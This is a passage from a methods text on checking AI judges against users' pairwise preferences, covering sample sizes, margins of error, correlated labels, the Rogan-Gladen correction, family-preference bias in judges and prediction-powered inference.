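or about 69% of pairs. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reach only 70%. Improving the rubric would help far more than improving the judge, and only the user's own choices can show whether a rubric is any good.

### How many pairs to collect

If a scorer agrees with users on a share p of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

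If a scorer agrees with human raters on 80% of 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 5.5 points, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Comparing the judge's accuracy on two candidate families takes more data, because both figures are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed for each family is roughly

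n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / g²

where p is now the average accuracy. With p at 0.8 and a gap of 7 points, n is 512, so a researcher needs about 500 pairs for each family, or 1,000 in total. If accuracy is nearer 65%, as it may be on close pairs, the figure rises to about 730 for each. Most published checks are far too small for this. Ning and colleagues' 100 attempts, for example, would amount to only about 14 per agent if they were spread evenly over the seven agents.

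Both formulas also assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same person usually aren't. A judge that misunderstands Ana may get most of her pairs wrong. The formula for a panel's effective number of votes applies here too, with one user's pairs in place of the judges. Suppose 50 users label 10 pairs each, and the results for any two pairs from the same user have a correlation of 0.1. Each user's 10 pairs are then worth about 5.3 independent ones, and all 500 about 263. Recruiting more users is therefore usually better than asking each one for more labels.

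### Correcting a win rate for known errors

Once researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the win rates calculated from its judgments. Omar and colleagues point out that these corrections can make the results more accurate, but don't show whether the judge should replace human raters.

One method comes from medicine, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let w be the share of pairs in which users really prefer system 1. Let a be how often the judge picks system 1 when users prefer it, and b how often it picks system 2 when users prefer that. The win rate that the judge reports for system 1 is

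q = a · w + (1 − b) · (1 − w)

The first term is correct verdicts for system 1, and the second is mistaken ones. Solving for w gives

w = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever system users prefer, and its verdicts give a win rate of 56%. The corrected win rate is (0.56 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or 60%, which is higher because the judge's random mistakes pulled the measured rate towards 50%.

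The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.6 turns a margin of error of 3 points into 5, before allowing for uncertainty in a and b. If the judge guesses at random, its verdicts contain no information about preferences, and the formula fails because a + b = 1 makes the divisor zero.

### When errors differ by family

The formula works only if a and b are right for the systems being compared. Suppose a Llama-based judge scores a Llama system and a Qwen system, each against the same baseline from a third family. Users like each system exactly as much as the baseline, so both true win rates are 50%. The judge favours the Llama system and underrates the Qwen one. (These numbers are illustrative.)

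| | Llama system | Qwen system |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge is right when users prefer the system | 85% | 75% |
| Judge is right when users prefer the baseline | 75% | 85% |
| Win rate reported by the judge | 55% | 45% |
| After one correction for both (a = b = 80%) | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| After a separate correction for each | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who pools the human labels finds that the judge is right 80% of the time in both situations and applies a single correction. This widens a false gap of 10 points to nearly 17. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are random and have shrunk a real difference, so it enlarges the gap that family preference created.

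A single correction can't change the order of the systems either. It applies the same formula to every win rate, and for any judge better than chance, a higher reported rate always gives a higher corrected rate. A system wrongly ranked first because of family preference will therefore still rank first after the correction.

Correcting the scores separately for each model family solves the problem, but requires enough human labels for each one. The error rates also have to come from the same kind of task as the scores being corrected, since family preference seems to vary with the task.

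Another method, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023), avoids estimating a and b. In its basic form, users label a random sample of the pairs. Researchers subtract the judge's win rate on that sample from the users' win rate, then add the difference to the judge's win rate on the remaining pairs. Suppose the judge picks system 1 in 56% of 5,000 unlabelled pairs. On another 300 pairs, it picks system 1 in 55% and users pick it in 59%. The estimate is 56% + 4 points, or 60%. Because the sample comes from the same two systems, the difference already includes the effect of any preference the judge has for one system's model family.

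But the gain in precision can be small. If the judge and the users disagree on 20% of pairs, the margin of error is about 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 from the 300 human labels alone. The judge's 5,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 40 more human labels would. Later versions of the method are more precise because they give an inaccurate judge less weight.

Both methods correct only the overall win rate and leave the individual verdicts unchanged. Suppose half the users want the plan and half want the songs, and the judge picks the wrong one for every user. Its win rate for the plan is still 50%, which is correct, so prediction-powered inference would change nothing. When researchers report a corrected win rate for personalised responses, they therefore also need to report how often the scorer matches each user's own choice.
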